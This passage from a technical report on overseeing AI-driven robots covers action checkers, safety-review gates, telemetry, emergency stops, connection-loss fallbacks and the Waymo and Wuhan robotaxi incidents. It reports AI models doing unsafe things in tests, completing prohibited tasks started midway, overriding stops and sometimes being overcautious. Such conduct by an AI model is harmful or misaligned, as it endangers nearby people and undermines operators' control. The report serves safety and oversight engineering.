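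Google did publish scores for two simpler tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting people within a metre. Google DeepMind compared ER 2 with its predecessor and two general-purpose models.

| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Detecting people within 1 metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

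ER 1.6 was only a few months old, and it did much worse than models not built for robots. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a robotics model is the better supervisor, or that a safety result for one version holds for another.

The 93.0% figure also doesn't separate missed people from false alarms, which have very different consequences. The interval between images is another problem, because a person walking at 1.4 metres a second could be 2.3 metres away in one image and 0.9 metres away in the next, already inside the one-metre limit. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 did halt a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. That is useful for pausing a task, but a planner that receives one image a second cannot replace a distance sensor on the robot.

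False alarms may be more common on real robots than in simulation. Zhu and colleagues found that some general-purpose models were overly cautious around real people, although they had worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. If a robot pauses too often, an operator might loosen the rules, so a trial should count needless stops as well as failures to detect people.

### A checker on the robot

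A checker on the robot can examine each action before the motors receive it, whether the model runs on board or in a data centre. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, a paper from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, Ando proposes a format for this called the Action Proposal Contract. The VLA's output counts as a proposal, and other software decides whether the robot carries it out. Each proposal has ten fields, filled in here for a robot about to close a kitchen drawer.

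| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task intent | Close the cutlery drawer |
| Skill identifier | Drawer-pushing skill, version 3 |
| Target state | Drawer flush with the cabinet |
| Preconditions | Drawer located; no hand in the opening |
| Constraints | At most 0.25 metres a second and 50 newtons; nobody within 1 metre |
| Time-to-live | 500 milliseconds |
| State confidence | 95% sure of the drawer's position |
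| Authority level | Execute if the checks succeed |
| Fallback policy | Stop and hold position |
| Audit identifier | Proposal number, model version, location of the log |

The checker first discards the proposal if it has expired, then tests the preconditions. It calculates speed from the distance between consecutive target positions. At 50 actions a second, the targets are 20 milliseconds apart, so a hand limited to 0.25 metres a second can travel at most 5 millimetres between them. If the model proposes a jump of 12 millimetres, the hand would have to move at 0.6 metres a second, so the checker rejects the proposal. To test a distance precondition, the checker needs a sensor reading that doesn't come from the model.

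Force is harder to check beforehand because an action chunk contains positions, not forces. Suppose the drawer is jammed and the servo pushes 10 newtons harder for every centimetre between the hand and its target. If the targets advance to 8 centimetres beyond the point where the drawer sticks, the push will reach 80 newtons. The robot can't predict this from the chunk alone, so it has to measure the force as it pushes and stop at 50 newtons, when the target is 5 centimetres ahead of the hand.

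Ando divides the authority to approve plans and stop the robot among systems according to their distance from the robot. A cloud system may propose a plan but should have no direct authority over stopping. A server on site approves, rejects or modifies proposals, and the robot has the final say over its own motion. In a home without a server, the robot would also have to do the server's job. The paper describes a design but does not report a trial of it.

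If the model fills in the constraints itself, a faulty model could propose loose ones, so the checker should also apply fixed limits that the model cannot change. The time-to-live must also suit where the model runs. With an expiry of 500 milliseconds, Ando's example, the checker would accept an answer from π0 in a distant cloud over 4G, which arrives 273 milliseconds after its image. It would reject answers that took more than a second, as some did when seven robots shared one chip in the test by Chiam and colleagues. Those robots would have stopped often, or their operator would have had to allow older proposals.

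Some checkers alter an action instead of rejecting it. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a system for testing general-purpose models on robots, has a guard that reduces any value above the arm's operating limit to that limit. The robot keeps moving, but it does something the model did not propose. A supervisor would want to know how often that happens.

Rejecting an action can itself be dangerous if the robot is already holding something. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes tests in which a VLA took over partway through a prohibited task. Several models that did not complete the task when they started from the beginning did complete it when they started from the middle. Others left it unfinished but did something else unsafe, such as dropping a bottle. The researchers trained a model to hold its position instead. A checker's fallback field therefore has to cover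 the object in the gripper as well as the arm.

### Gentle movements with harmful results

A checker with the same limits of 0.25 metres a second, 50 newtons and one metre would treat four movements as follows. The figures are illustrative.

| Movement | Speed | Force | Nearest person | Checker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a jammed drawer | 0.1 m/s | Rising towards 80 N | 2 m | Stops the push at 50 N |
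| Swinging an empty hand over the counter | 0.6 m/s | None | 2 m | Rejects it |
| Lowering a phone into a bowl of water | 0.1 m/s | 2 N | 2 m | Accepts it |
| Carrying milk over a power strip | 0.2 m/s | 5 N | 2 m | Accepts it |

The last two come from real tests, in which Zhu and colleagues recorded Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. Numerical limits cannot catch such actions, because the harm depends on what the objects are. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a humanoid with numerical rules for slowing down and stopping near people, based on an international standard for industrial robots. A rule such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" is hard to express numerically, because no single sensor reading corresponds to it.

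More detailed rules help with only some hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that rule-based blocking works for explicit hazards but struggles when the instruction is harmless and the danger develops in the robot's surroundings. Stopping the robot may also be the wrong response. If it has left a pan on a lit stove, someone or something still has to turn the stove off.

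To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves. In other tasks, the danger is along the route, such as a laptop between a cup and its coaster, or appears suddenly, as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell towards it. The rest involve planted instructions or require the robot to remember an earlier event, such as a pan being heated. Six leading general-purpose models caused harm in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs, counting potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as well as actual injury or damage. These results show that a capable planner can't be the only safeguard.

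The researchers' remedy, LEASH, is an image-based checker with three gates. The first reviews the instruction before planning starts, the second reviews each proposed action, and the third reviews steps the robot can't undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. At each gate, a separate model receives the current camera images, a short history and a written safety policy, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate allows the step only if the score is above a threshold. If a gate rejects an action, the planner has to propose another.

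A model that monitors a robot while it works has to be fast. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, took about 20 seconds per review, and each task needed ten or more reviews, which would have added over three minutes. The researchers switched to decision models, which answer a fixed question with a score instead of writing text. With these models, harm fell for all six planners, and four of them caused none on the physical robot.

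That last result is encouraging, but 13 physical tasks are too few to provide strong evidence of safety. The planner and the gates also share one policy, so a hazard its writers overlooked could get past both. One of the two decision models the researchers tried is an OpenAI cloud service. An operator who chose it would need a network connection for every review and would send camera images to another company, even if the planner and VLA ran on the robot.

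Without such gates, the operator depends on the planner's own refusals, which vary from model to model. In tests for *Inspect Robots*, four of six models refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most of their 20 trials. If the provider updates a cloud planner, this behaviour may change without the operator noticing.

### Telemetry from homes

When the models run on a home robot, the maker can monitor them only through telemetry. In the best-known study of what a humanoid sends out, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) analysed the software and encryption of the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and observed the robot in operation. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a summary by the Czech university institute CIIRC, reports that the G1 sent telemetry to remote servers every 300 seconds. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack,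 data leaks to China* says that the robot connected by itself within seconds of being switched on, and that the captured samples contained sound, video, location and laser measurements of the surroundings.

Accounts differ on what the telemetry contains. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* says only that it "could potentially include" audio, visual and spatial data. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reports that Unitree disputes the findings and says it does not collect private or sensitive data without authorisation. No independent audit has resolved this disagreement.

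Telemetry reports sent every five minutes would do little to prevent an accident, whatever they contained, because a robot that performs 50 actions a second performs 15,000 between reports. The reports could help the robot's maker find a worn joint or a recurring fault, but the household would lose privacy without getting live supervision.

Live supervision would take far more data. If a home robot ran π0 twice a second and forwarded everything the model received, it would send about 340 megabytes an hour, mostly pictures of the home. Sending only the action chunks would take about 10 megabytes an hour. A maker could use those to detect sudden jerks, excessive speed or repeated failed attempts, but could not tell whether the robot had put a phone or a potato in the water. The images that would show a harmful action also show the household, so no choice of telemetry gives the maker the full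 safety benefit without reducing privacy.

Checking the images inside the home avoids part of this conflict. The robot could run a small decision model itself and report only that it rejected an action, the reason, and the model version. Ando also places privacy filtering on a nearby server, before data reach the cloud. A local checker would use some of the robot's computing power and battery, and might be less accurate than a large cloud model. For a home, reports of rejected actions and force-limit stops, with a short video only if the household agrees, seem a better default than a continuous stream. These reports would also give the maker a reason to investigate.

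Consent is complicated because a robot's cameras also record visitors. According to Google DeepMind's documentation, Google requires developers to keep identifiable people away from a robot that uses its models until those people have been notified and have consented, and it asks developers to blur faces. On the free tier, Google may use the inputs to improve its products. A laboratory can follow the consent rule by having visitors sign a form at the door, but a family would have to notify every guest and delivery driver and get their consent.

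Owners can restrict telemetry. Humanoid Guide's list of ways to reduce exposure from the G1 includes separating the robot from the rest of the home or office network and disabling its remote-access service. But if an owner cuts off all outgoing data, the maker also stops receiving warnings of faults. If the maker had the robot send safety reports separately from images and sound, the owner could block the images and sound while the maker still received the reports.

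## Stopping a robot on command

Someone who sees a robot about to cause harm needs a way to stop it. The five common ways differ in who can use them and what has to be working at the time.

- A button on the robot. Anyone nearby can press it, but they have to reach a moving machine first.
- A local wireless stop, which is a hand-held transmitter that signals the robot directly. Its user can stay at a distance but must have it to hand.
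- A remote stop for one machine, which the operator's or maker's staff send over a network.
- A fleet-wide stop, which sends the same command to every robot.
- Withdrawal of the cloud model, in which the provider's servers stop answering the robot's requests.

A stop button in a phone app may send its command through the maker's servers, even when the phone and the robot are in the same room. The button is then a remote stop, though it may look like a local wireless one, and it won't work when the home's internet connection is down.

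The button and the hand-held transmitter work wherever the models run, as long as they act directly on the motors and not through the model. The other methods depend more on where the models run.

| | On-device | Edge server | Cloud | Hybrid with a cloud planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop for one robot | Works if the robot is online, which its models don't require | Works over the site's network | Works while the robot is online | Works while the robot is online |
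| Fleet-wide stop | Reaches only the robots that are online | Reaches every robot on the site's network | Reaches only the robots that are online | Reaches only the robots that are online |
| Withdrawal of the model | No effect | Ends new movement commands, but only whoever runs the server can do it | Ends new movement commands | Ends new steps; the robot can finish the current one |

Remote stops are least certain to work when the AI runs on the robot itself. The robot can work normally without a connection, so its operator may not find out that a stop command can't reach it until they try to send one.

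Stopping a whole fleet at once can also do harm. Sixty-four warehouse robots can halt in the aisles, but 3,000 robotaxis that braked wherever they were would block streets and strand passengers in traffic. For cars, a fleet-wide stop should usually mean accepting no new trips and parking somewhere safe. The command also needs strong protection against intruders, who could use it to halt every machine.

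### Withdrawing the cloud model

A robot keeps moving after its cloud model stops responding because it still has the rest of its last action chunk to carry out, and another chunk may already be on its way. The server test by Chiam and colleagues used 1.6-second chunks. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 2.4 metres during one full chunk of that length.

A robot that loses only its planner can continue for longer because it can still finish its current step, which may take ten seconds or more. What it does next depends on its own software. It might hold its position or repeat the step.

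Withdrawal is therefore a poor emergency stop, though it is useful for taking a faulty model out of service. Before withdrawing the model, a provider with time to prepare could have the planner command each robot to put down what it is holding and park.

The provider has no such power over a model that runs on board. Google could end a tester's access to new versions of its on-device VLA, but the copy on the robot would keep working unless it contained a licence check that needed the network. Such a check would let the provider stop the model, but it would also make the robot depend on a connection again.

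### Why a stop should bypass the model

A stop command given by voice or text goes through the model that may be at fault. The model might misinterpret the command or give it too little weight. Even a model that interprets it correctly can't respond until it next runs, which may not happen until the robot has finished its current chunk of actions.

A stop can also fail after it seems to have worked. Suppose a stop program holds the robot still by setting each joint's target to its current position. If the VLA is still running, its next chunk arrives within half a second and overwrites those targets, and the robot moves again.

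A separate safety controller avoids both problems. This is a small computer between the models and the motors that runs no trained model. When it receives a stop command, it discards all further chunks and slows the motors itself. It can then disconnect their power, and it does so immediately if the robot fails to slow down. The button, the hand-held transmitter and the remote stop should all connect to this controller. The remote command still has to cross a network, but it no longer depends on the model to carry it out.

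European law takes a similar position. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once commanded. Stop controls must take priority over start controls, and releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine. A robot that moved again when the next chunk arrived would seem to violate these rules. The regulation also gives makers a reason to keep trained models out of the stop function, because it puts safety functions based on self-evolving machine learning on the stricter of its two lists for conformity assessment.

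### Cutting the power or keeping it on

Engineers distinguish three stop categories, which come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What happens | Where it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | A wheeled robot whose brakes close when the power goes off | A humanoid falls |
| 1 | The robot stops under control, then the motors lose power | A humanoid that can sit or kneel first | It takes longer and needs a working controller |
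| 2 | The robot stops under control and the motors keep their power | A humanoid that has to stay standing or hold something | A later fault can still move it |

A humanoid falls over in a category 0 stop because its motors keep it upright. Its weight is high above two small feet, and the motors in its legs make constant corrections even when it appears to stand still. Without power, the knees fold and the body falls in whichever direction it was leaning, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The gripper may also open, and a hot pan dropped from one metre reaches the floor in less than half a second.

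The European Union's rules correspond fairly closely to these categories, though they don't use the numbers. A normal stop brings the machine safely to rest and then cuts the power, as in category 1. An operational stop keeps the power on, as in category 2, and the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Other provisions forbid the machine to drop what it is holding and require it to be stable enough not to fall over. A humanoid that collapsed when someone pressed the stop button would probably break several of these rules.

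IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Both end with the power off, so a humanoid should lower itself first, and it needs its balance software to do that. In Figure's Helix 02, a stop would have to block the planning and action layers while leaving the balance layer running. If the balance layer is a trained model, the stop still depends partly on a trained model, and the only fallback is to cut the power and let the robot fall.

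In some situations, no stop category is a good choice. If a robot's arm has trapped someone's hand against a counter, keeping the power on may hold the hand there. Cutting the power may let the person push the arm away, or may bring the arm's full weight down on the hand. The maker has to decide beforehand what the robot should do, perhaps by having it back away slightly before it stops.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

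The distance a robot covers between the appearance of a hazard and standstill follows from a short formula:

distance = speed × (noticing time + network delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table is for a robot that moves at 1.5 metres a second and brakes by slowing 2 metres a second every second. Its braking distance is 1.5² ÷ 4, or 0.56 metres. The network is the slowest connection that Jiang and colleagues consider, a 4G link to a distant cloud. The one-way delay is 125 milliseconds (25 for the 4G link and 100 for the cloud), and the robot covers 0.19 metres in that time. The noticing times are assumptions and include the time to press the button. Distances are in metres.

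| What triggers the stop | Noticing time | While noticing | During network delay | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the robot | 0.05 s | 0.08 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Person nearby with a transmitter | 1 s | 1.50 | Almost 0 | 0.56 | 2.06 |
| Remote supervisor watching this robot | 1 s | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Remote supervisor looking at another screen | 5 s | 7.50 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 8.25 |

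Even on this slow connection, the time an attentive supervisor takes to notice the danger adds eight times as much stopping distance as the network delay. The ratio is the same at any speed, because the robot moves at full speed during both delays. Noticing the danger half a second sooner would save 75 centimetres, compared with 19 centimetres from eliminating the network delay entirely.

The calculation slightly underestimates the distance for the remote supervisor because it leaves out the delay in the camera picture. If the picture takes another 125 milliseconds to arrive, the total for the attentive supervisor rises from 2.25 to 2.44 metres. Compressing and displaying the video would add more.

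If a child steps out one metre in front of this robot, only the onboard sensor can stop it in time. Even a person standing beside the robot with a transmitter would react too late, so faster networks can't make a remote stop a substitute for local collision avoidance. A remote stop is still valuable when harm develops over several seconds or minutes, for example when a robot keeps loading boxes onto a shelf that has started to bend.

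The assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second squared should also be checked. A wheeled robot may be able to brake harder, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly mid-step may topple. Its maker should measure the braking distance with the heaviest load the robot may carry.

### Remote supervision under the EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The EU amended it in July 2026 but left that date in place, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. A Northern Ireland Assembly note gives the same date. The amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. Machines that reach the market before January 2027 can remain on sale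 under the older Machinery Directive.

The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without constant interaction from an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a remote person receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously.

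- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- The function must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices work.
- The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention.
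- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The last rule removes some of the independence that on-device inference provides. A warehouse robot with all its models on board could work without a network, but if it needs a supervisory function, it can't lawfully operate without a link to its supervisor. Read literally, the rule on visibility blocks even a remote stop when the camera view fails, which is when a supervisor might most want to send one. The robot would then have to stop by itself, which is another reason to put the safety controller on board.

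European Union rules require the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered an action, so preventing collisions does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must also work in an enclosed, guarded zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. These rules are consistent with the stopping-distance calculation, in which a remote person reacts too late to protect someone close to the robot.

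Someone who steers a robot's arm through a chore does more than the supervisory function permits. The rules for remote-controlled machinery seem to fit better. These machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if they receive a stop signal, if they detect a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected validation signal doesn't arrive in time.

Of the report's three examples, the warehouse fleet is the clearest case for these rules. The Regulation doesn't cover robotaxis, because it excludes motor vehicles that come under the EU's vehicle-approval law. The home humanoid's status is uncertain, because the Regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A maker could argue that a humanoid with Wi-Fi is such an appliance, and a regulator could reply that a walking machine with two arms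 is too different from a vacuum cleaner to count as one.

### California's freeway order

Regulators can rarely stop a robot directly, so they order its operator to stop, and the operator's systems carry out the order. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used this power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

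Two incidents prompted the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. But the DMV had seen similar incursions and corrective measures earlier in the year, and it concluded that the freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

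The order restricted Waymo's permits rather than altering its cars. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), it covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, so Waymo had to keep its cars off the freeways. The company can comply with an order like this by changing the routes it assigns, so it matters little where inference runs or whether any one car is connected.

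Waymo can control its fleet beyond the state line, where the DMV has no authority. The company also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while rides on surface streets continued at more than half a million a week, according to Sataua. Pausing freeway rides was enough to remove the hazard the DMV had identified, and passengers kept most of the service.

Waymo had imposed a similar restriction on itself in May, after earlier incidents in construction zones. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that 3,871 cars were to avoid highways until they received a software update. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, and by November cars were entering closures again. The pause had kept the cars away from the hazard but had not ensured that the fix would work. Potter reports that the DMV now wants proof that the system can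 reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has set no date for a decision.

An order of this kind came six days after the Burlingame incursion, which is too slow for an emergency. California has a faster procedure, though it too works through the company. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and have two minutes to direct their fleets out of a zone. A car driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres in that time. The two-minute limit is short enough to keep most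 cars away from a fire, but a firefighter standing in front of a car still depends on that car's own sensors.

### Testing a stop function

An operator or inspector can test a stop function in a cleared space, with dummies in place of people and a support frame for any robot that might fall.

1. Press the button while the robot is moving at full speed with its heaviest permitted load. Measure the time and distance to standstill.
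2. Repeat the test with the hand-held transmitter at the edge of its stated range, and with the remote stop over the slowest network the robot will use. Record the slowest result as well as the average.
3. Leave the model running after a stop and let it send new chunks. None of them should move the robot.
4. Freeze the program that runs the model, then press the button. The robot should stop as it did before.
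5. Stop a humanoid in mid-step, on a slope and while it is reaching forward. It should neither fall nor drop what it is holding.
6. Release the button. The robot should stay still until someone deliberately restarts it.
7. Place a dummy in the robot's path without warning the remote supervisor. Measure the supervisor's noticing time during an ordinary shift, with the usual number of robots to watch.
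8. Repeat that test with nobody supervising, if the robot can operate that way. Its own sensors should prevent the collision.
9. Send a fleet-wide stop with one robot switched off and another out of range. The system should report which robots did not confirm the command, and neither should resume work when it reconnects.
10. Withdraw the cloud model halfway through a task. Time how long the robot keeps moving, and note what it does with the object in its gripper.
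11. Press the robot's arm against a force gauge and trigger each kind of stop. Record whether the force falls, stays the same or rises.

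## Keeping a robot safe when its connection fails

A person can choose when to press a stop button, but a connection can fail at any time, including when a robot is carrying a hot pan or a car is crossing a bridge. Nobody can then tell the machine what to do, so its maker has to decide beforehand how it will detect the failure and respond. Such decisions left robotaxis standing in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026.

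### Detecting a lost or slow link

A robot can detect a broken link only when an expected message doesn't arrive, so the server sends it a message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals.

1. It restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. With ten heartbeats a second, the timer normally reaches a tenth of a second.
2. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost.
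3. To detect a slow link, the robot sends the server a numbered message and measures how long the reply takes. Heartbeats don't reveal a constant delay, because ten of them still arrive every second, each two seconds late.
4. The robot checks the age of each command. The server attaches the number of the camera image on which it based the command, and the robot looks up when it took that image. Both times come from the robot's own clock, so it doesn't matter if the server's clock is wrong.
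5. It discards any command that is too old, even if the link seems healthy.
6. When a lost link returns, it discards the commands that were held up in the network and asks for new ones. Otherwise it might carry out a "move forward" from before the interruption.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If a separate networking program on the server sends the heartbeats, they will continue after the model has crashed, so the program that produces the commands should send them itself. The robot should also send heartbeats to the server, because otherwise the operator's staff may mistake a robot that has lost its link for an idle one.

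Heartbeats also can't show that a remote person is too busy to answer. The robot needs a second timer that starts when it asks a question and triggers a fallback if no answer comes in time. How long it can wait depends on the kind of remote support. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for driverless vehicles on fixed routes, distinguishes remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. A robot that someone is steering can tolerate an interruption of only a fraction of a second, while one that has parked and asked for advice can wait for minutes. A robot that only sends telemetry may be able to work offline for hours, unless the law requires a working link to a supervisor.

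### Setting the timeout

Suppose a person steers a warehouse robot remotely, and the robot keeps moving at 1.5 metres a second until the timeout. The server sends ten heartbeats a second, and the network loses 1% of them at random. Two losses in a row then occur about once in 10,000 heartbeats, or every 17 minutes, and three in a row about once in a million. The table shows what these illustrative figures mean for one robot and for a fleet of 64.

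| Missing heartbeats before the robot stops | Timeout | Distance covered before it starts to brake | Needless stops, one robot | Needless stops, 64 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 s | 0.23 m | Every 10 seconds | Six a second |
| 2 | 0.25 s | 0.38 m | Every 17 minutes | Every 16 seconds |
| 3 | 0.35 s | 0.53 m | Every 28 hours | Every 26 minutes |
| 4 | 0.45 s | 0.68 m | Every 117 days | Every 44 hours |

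Four missing heartbeats looks like a good choice if messages are lost at random, but real networks usually lose them in bursts, for example when a robot moves from one Wi-Fi access point to the next. If that handover interrupts the link for a second, every setting in the table stops the robot. A timeout of 1.5 seconds would avoid the stop, but after a real failure the robot would travel 2.25 metres on an old command before it began to brake.

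A two-stage response reduces the conflict. The robot could slow to 0.5 metres per second after 0.35 seconds without a heartbeat, and stop only after 1.5 seconds. If it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 1.35 metres before the final braking, instead of the 2.25 metres it would cover without slowing. A one-second handover then causes a brief slowdown rather than a stop.

The maker can also start from the distance it considers acceptable:

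longest safe timeout = permitted distance ÷ speed

If a robot moves at 1.5 metres a second and may travel only half a metre on an old command, it needs a timeout of a third of a second. If the network can't deliver commands that often, the robot has to move more slowly. An operator may be tempted to lengthen the timeout instead, because doing so ends needless stops immediately, while the added risk goes unnoticed until the connection fails with someone in the robot's way.

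The age limit on commands involves the same trade-off. Like the time-to-live in Ando's proposals, it has to be long enough to allow for the server's normal delay. But with a limit of one second, this robot could move 1.5 metres after an image was taken and still act on the command based on it.

### Choosing between continuing, finishing, retreating and stopping

Once the robot has detected the failure, its software can choose a response in five steps.

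1. Can the robot still detect obstacles and control its own movements? If not, it should stop at once.
2. Does it need the lost service to work safely? If not, it can continue and store its reports until the link returns.
3. Can it finish the current step by itself? If so, it should usually do that, because a box on a shelf is safer than a box in a gripper.
4. Would standing still create a danger at this spot? If so, it should retreat slowly to a safer place.
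5. If none of these applies, it should stop and hold its position.

| Situation | What the robot loses | Fallback | What it needs on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home humanoid folding towels, with all its models on board | Telemetry | Continue | Everything it already uses |
| Warehouse robot placing a box | Cloud planner | Finish the step, then wait | Action layer and obstacle detection |
| Warehouse robot in front of a fire exit | Action layer on the site's server | Retreat to a marked waiting place | A stored map and simple navigation |
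| Humanoid carrying a hot pan while a person steers it | The person | Put the pan down, then stop | A skill for finding a clear surface |
| Robotaxi on an elevated road | Remote assistance | Drive on to a place where it can leave the lane | The full driving system |

The last column shows that a fallback has to be something the robot can do on its own. A robot that gets every movement from a server can't retreat when the connection fails, unless its maker has also given it a simpler program for this. Makers that move the action layer off the robot to save power and weight therefore still have to put some navigation software on it.

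For a car, the hardest part is deciding what counts as a minimal risk condition. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous because a driver approaching at 80 kilometres an hour, who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, needs about 75 metres to stop. Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should set minimum requirements for this condition. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably classify it as Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, instead of Level 4, where the system handles its own failures. On that view, a robotaxi that stops in a lane whenever its link fails is less automated than its maker claims.

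### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan, some of them in the lanes of the city's ring roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes what happened to one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

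Another passenger saw an on-screen message that the driving system was faulty and staff would arrive in about five minutes, according to FintecDaily's article on the later restart, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and got out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a different passenger who pressed the button repeatedly, but the system ended each call. That passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

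The accounts of the cause come from different sources and deserve different degrees of confidence.

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| Wuhan police | Several cars stopped in the road and could not move. The preliminary finding was a system failure. Passengers got out safely, nobody was hurt, and the investigation continued. |
| Press and outside experts | Between 80 and more than 100 cars stopped, and other vehicles ran into some of them. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's back end, the company's central servers. |
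| Baidu | Customer service staff spoke of a network fault. By early September, the company had not disclosed the specific cause, its repairs or its changes to the system. |

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the outage, gives the most specific explanation. It says the cars lost their connection to the cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It doesn't say who established this. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars stopped at once. A faulty update or a shared data error could also stop many cars together, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. FintecDaily notes that Apollo Go had suspended its service in August 2024 because of a map fault.

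The passengers' accounts partly support the communication theory. Lu's car left the carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could still move under some form of control. At least one emergency call connected within seconds, which suggests that the mobile network had not failed completely and that the fault was closer to Baidu's servers. If so, a second SIM card in each car would not have helped.

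The fallback made the consequences worse, whatever broke the link. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over. One car stopped in its lane blocks that lane until someone moves it, but a hundred stopped on the same evening can overwhelm the recovery crews and phone lines. A maker should therefore judge a fallback by what would happen if the whole fleet used it at once.

#### The suspension and the halt to new permits

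Accounts conflict on whether operations resumed the next day. Wang reports that customer service said they had, while later articles say that customer service confirmed a suspension throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The suspension lasted about four months. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said that it had begun an investigation and would publish the results.

A few weeks after the outage, the Chinese government stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits nationwide. Gioino (2026), citing Bloomberg in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, writes that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The halt also affected Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan. Permits were available again by 23 July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*.

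Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, mostly on quieter suburban roads. FintecDaily reports that some users in Caidian, one of the three, could order a ride but waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August, the service updated its risk notice to list network failures, communication interruptions, hacking and power cuts as known risks that users accept when they order a ride. The notice did not cover what the car would do if its connection failed again.

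### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

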